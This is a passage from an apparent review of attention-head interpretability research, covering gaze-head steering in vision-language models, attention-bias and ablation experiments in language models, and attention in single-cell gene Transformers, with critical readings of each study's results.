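|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.1% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.2% | 12.0% | 0.2% | 500 |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 68.7% | 13.0% | 2.7% | 100 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.7% | 31.0% | 0.8% | 140 |
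| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.0% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 160 |
| Bunny-3B | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10 |

Choosing the best head count after seeing the results slightly inflates each model's score, but it can't explain a gap between 14.6% and 83.1%. The method failed in Bunny and was weak in two LLaVA models. All three keep the image-processing part of the network frozen while the language part learns to use it. Gandikota and Bau suggest that this freezing explains the poor results, but they have not tested it in a controlled comparison.

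They could also change the target during a description. When they switched the target panel every 50 tokens, the order of the description followed their schedule with a rank correlation of 0.87. In one example, the model kept numbering its panels 1, 2, 3 while describing whichever panel the heads attended to. When they redirected the heads to one object in ordinary photographs, the model named that object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they redirected other heads.

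Gandikota and Bau added no bias to the text tokens, but the attention weights in each row sum to one, so a large positive bias on one panel also reduces the weight on the text. This could help explain why redirecting all heads produced nonsense, since a model can hardly answer a question it no longer attends to. The other-heads control still shows that it matters which heads attend to the panel.

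### Correct attention and a wrong answer

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used images in which people had marked the region that contains the evidence for an answer. In several families of vision-language models, the deeper layers gave more attention to this region than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. In one case, the model attended to the right region but wrongly linked "logitech" to "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training text.

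This is compatible with the gaze-head result. Attention affects which part of the image supplies information, but later computation can process that information incorrectly or override it with a prediction based on language alone. Liu and colleagues also averaged attention over all the heads in a layer, so the few heads that steer the answer could have been attending elsewhere.

Their remedy uses the attention weights to edit the image instead of changing the weights directly. They picked the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the marked regions, highlighted the parts of the image those layers attended to, and gave the model the edited image. Accuracy improved across LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training. The attention maps therefore contained useful information that the models had not fully used.

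### More attention to function words

Extra attention can have almost no effect in language models. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model carry information across a sentence. They added a bias of up to 2 to the attention scores of these tokens in every head of every layer. They report that the largest bias increased attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%.

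| Model | Random seeds | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | None that was significant |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.82 points better at short distances, up to 1.53 worse at longer ones |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | None that was significant |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5.03 points worse |

The LLaMA results rest on two seeds each, so they are only tentative evidence of harm to the larger model. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five places back, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90.

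The rise is puzzlingly small. A bias of 2 multiplies a token's weight by $7.39/(1 + 6.39m)$, where $m$ is the share of attention that all the biased tokens already had. A factor of 1.16 to 1.24 would require function words to have had about 80% of the attention beforehand, which is unlikely in models with strong sinks on the first token. For OPT-1.3B, the reported starting value for function words (0.0113) is the same as the average for all tokens at that distance. The check may therefore have mixed function words with others, in which case the weight on function words rose by more than 24%.

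The same study shows how a sink can distort an average. Dangal and Shakya measured how attention falls with distance, and by 80 tokens it was 82% to 92% below its level at 5 tokens. At exactly 100 tokens it jumped to 3.7 times that level in LLaMA-1B and 2.6 times in OPT, because their sampling made the token 100 places back coincide with the first token of the text, where the sink is. They left this distance out of their analysis.

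They also argue that the rate of this fall does not predict how well a model retrieves facts. Given four made-up names in a text, OPT ranked the right one first in 84.0% of trials at 80 tokens, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA-1B. Attention fell further in LLaMA-1B, so this difference is in the direction the fall would predict, though they describe it as the opposite. Both models retrieved more accurately at longer distances, which is better evidence for their view, but longer distances also put more text between the competing facts.

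The null results are good evidence that average attention to a kind of word is a poor guide to its importance, but they are weaker evidence about individual heads. In the gaze-head experiments, changing 100 selected heads controlled the answer, while changing all of them ruined it, so a bias applied to every head could easily hide an effect that a few heads have.

### Attention between genes

scGPT and Geneformer are Transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, with genes as their tokens. Biologists have used a large attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, compared this reading with experiments that silenced one gene at a time and recorded which others changed.

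The table gives the results for Geneformer in two human cell lines. The measure (AUROC) is the probability that a gene that changed gets a higher score than one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Basis for the prediction | K562 cells | RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between the two genes | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between their activity | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| How much the second gene's activity varies | 0.881 | 0.866 |
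| Three simple properties of the second gene | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to those three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

A gene whose activity varies a lot is likely to change no matter which gene is silenced. This variability predicts the outcome better than attention does, and adding attention does not improve the prediction. Attention fails to beat simple gene properties, which serve as the baseline here as position does for grammar.

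The attention patterns carry some biological information. Weights in early layers partly matched known interactions between proteins, and those in late layers partly matched a database of known regulatory links, with an AUROC of 0.75 in one late layer. A follow-up, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), found a similar division in the models' residual streams, which contained plenty of information about which genes are active together but little about which gene controls which.

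Kendiukhov's ablations are less convincing than the baselines. Removing the 50 heads that best matched the regulatory database, out of 324, lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. But 0.704 is also the AUROC for attention in layer 13. If the ablation tests took their predictions from that layer, removing parts of later layers could not have changed those predictions. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the result exactly unchanged. The heads that match the database best tend to be in late layers, so removing them may have had little effect for the same reason.

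Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the study lacks a decisive positive control, a realistic case in which the method recovers regulation known to exist. Without one, a null result could be due to the test rather than the model.

### Backup heads and unnatural states

Ablation can make a useful head seem unnecessary. Suppose two heads both bring information about the subject to the verb, and either is enough. Removing one changes nothing, so each appears unnecessary, although removing both would break agreement. Backup heads, which take over when another head is missing, cause the same problem. Researchers can look for such heads by removing heads in groups, or by holding later heads at their original outputs so they can't compensate.

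Ablating a head by setting its output to zero can also make the head look more important than it is. Later layers may rely on the output having a typical size and direction, so zeroing it can disrupt them even if the head carried no information about the text. Replacing the output with its average over many texts keeps the average and removes only the variation around it.

In the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the wrong programs did far more damage than removing the heads altogether, probably because heads that normally attend to a sink began adding content from other tokens. The damage from an intervention therefore depends on how unusual the new state is, as well as on how much the model needed the old one. A fair control should disturb the model about as much as the intervention it is compared with.

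### Why a head attends to a token

The feature pairs in HeadVis suggest which properties of two tokens produce a high attention score. Interventions can test this by changing only part of a query or key.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from pairs of tokens that do or don't share a chosen property. They average the product of query and key over each group and subtract:

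$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}].$$

If the two groups differ only in the property, what remains comes from that property. The main directions of $\Delta C$ show where the head represents it in queries and in keys. In small trained heads with known properties, the method found the right number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions to keep the properties separate.

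They applied it to heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out members of a category, such as the fruits in a list. Each of five categories corresponded to a single direction. To test the directions, they swapped only that part of two keys:

$$\tilde k_a = k_a + P(k_b - k_a), \qquad \tilde k_b = k_b + P(k_a - k_b),$$

where $P$ keeps only the chosen directions. This is a narrow form of patching. Swapping the category part of a fruit and an animal moved much of the attention from one to the other, while swapping the same number of random directions moved far less. Some attention stayed behind, so the head also used properties that the method had not found.

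After a text such as "the jam is in box Z", another set of heads used both the object's identity and its place in the list to find the right box. Swapping either one moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

Lee and colleagues can then write each score as the sum of an identity part, an order part and an unexplained remainder. Their swaps show what causes the attention but not whether the model's answer depends on it. The method also requires researchers to decide in advance which property to look for.

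A head's learned weights may suggest candidates for intervention. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) study the product of a head's query and key matrices. The singular vectors of this product are the pairs of directions the head compares most strongly. They prove that if a head learns to attend only when one feature is present in the query token and another in the key token, the product has a single such pair. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, the pair lines up exactly with those two features. The proof concerns a simplified model, but a prediction they derived from it also held in GPT-2 and Pythia.

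In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each matrix in a small four-layer language model into a sum of simple pieces, without choosing a property first. They trained the pieces so that only a few are needed for any one input. The output also has to stay about the same when any combination of the others is removed, including combinations chosen to change it the most. This guards against the backup problem, since two pieces that can replace each other can't both count as unnecessary.

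An attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of pieces:

$$s_{ij} \propto \sum_{c,c'} (x_i \cdot v_c)\,\big(u_c^{\top} R_{i-j}\, u_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j).$$

The first factor measures how strongly the attending token activates query piece $c$, and the last does the same for the attended token and key piece $c'$. The middle factor measures how well the two pieces match at that distance, which $R_{i-j}$ encodes.

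One pair of pieces produced much of the attention to previous and other recent tokens in several heads of the same layer. Removing the pair's query piece sharply reduced this attention in every head that had it, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. One head looked like the model's previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but other heads shared this behaviour. This complicates the description of an induction circuit as two heads.

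Bushnaq and colleagues also found a pair that connects forms of "to be" and similar verbs with an earlier "it". In "it is unusual", a heatmap would show the verb attending to its subject, but the same pair often makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The model learned this link from text, and removing the normalization would not eliminate it. However, the link is cruder than the grammatical relation it resembles.
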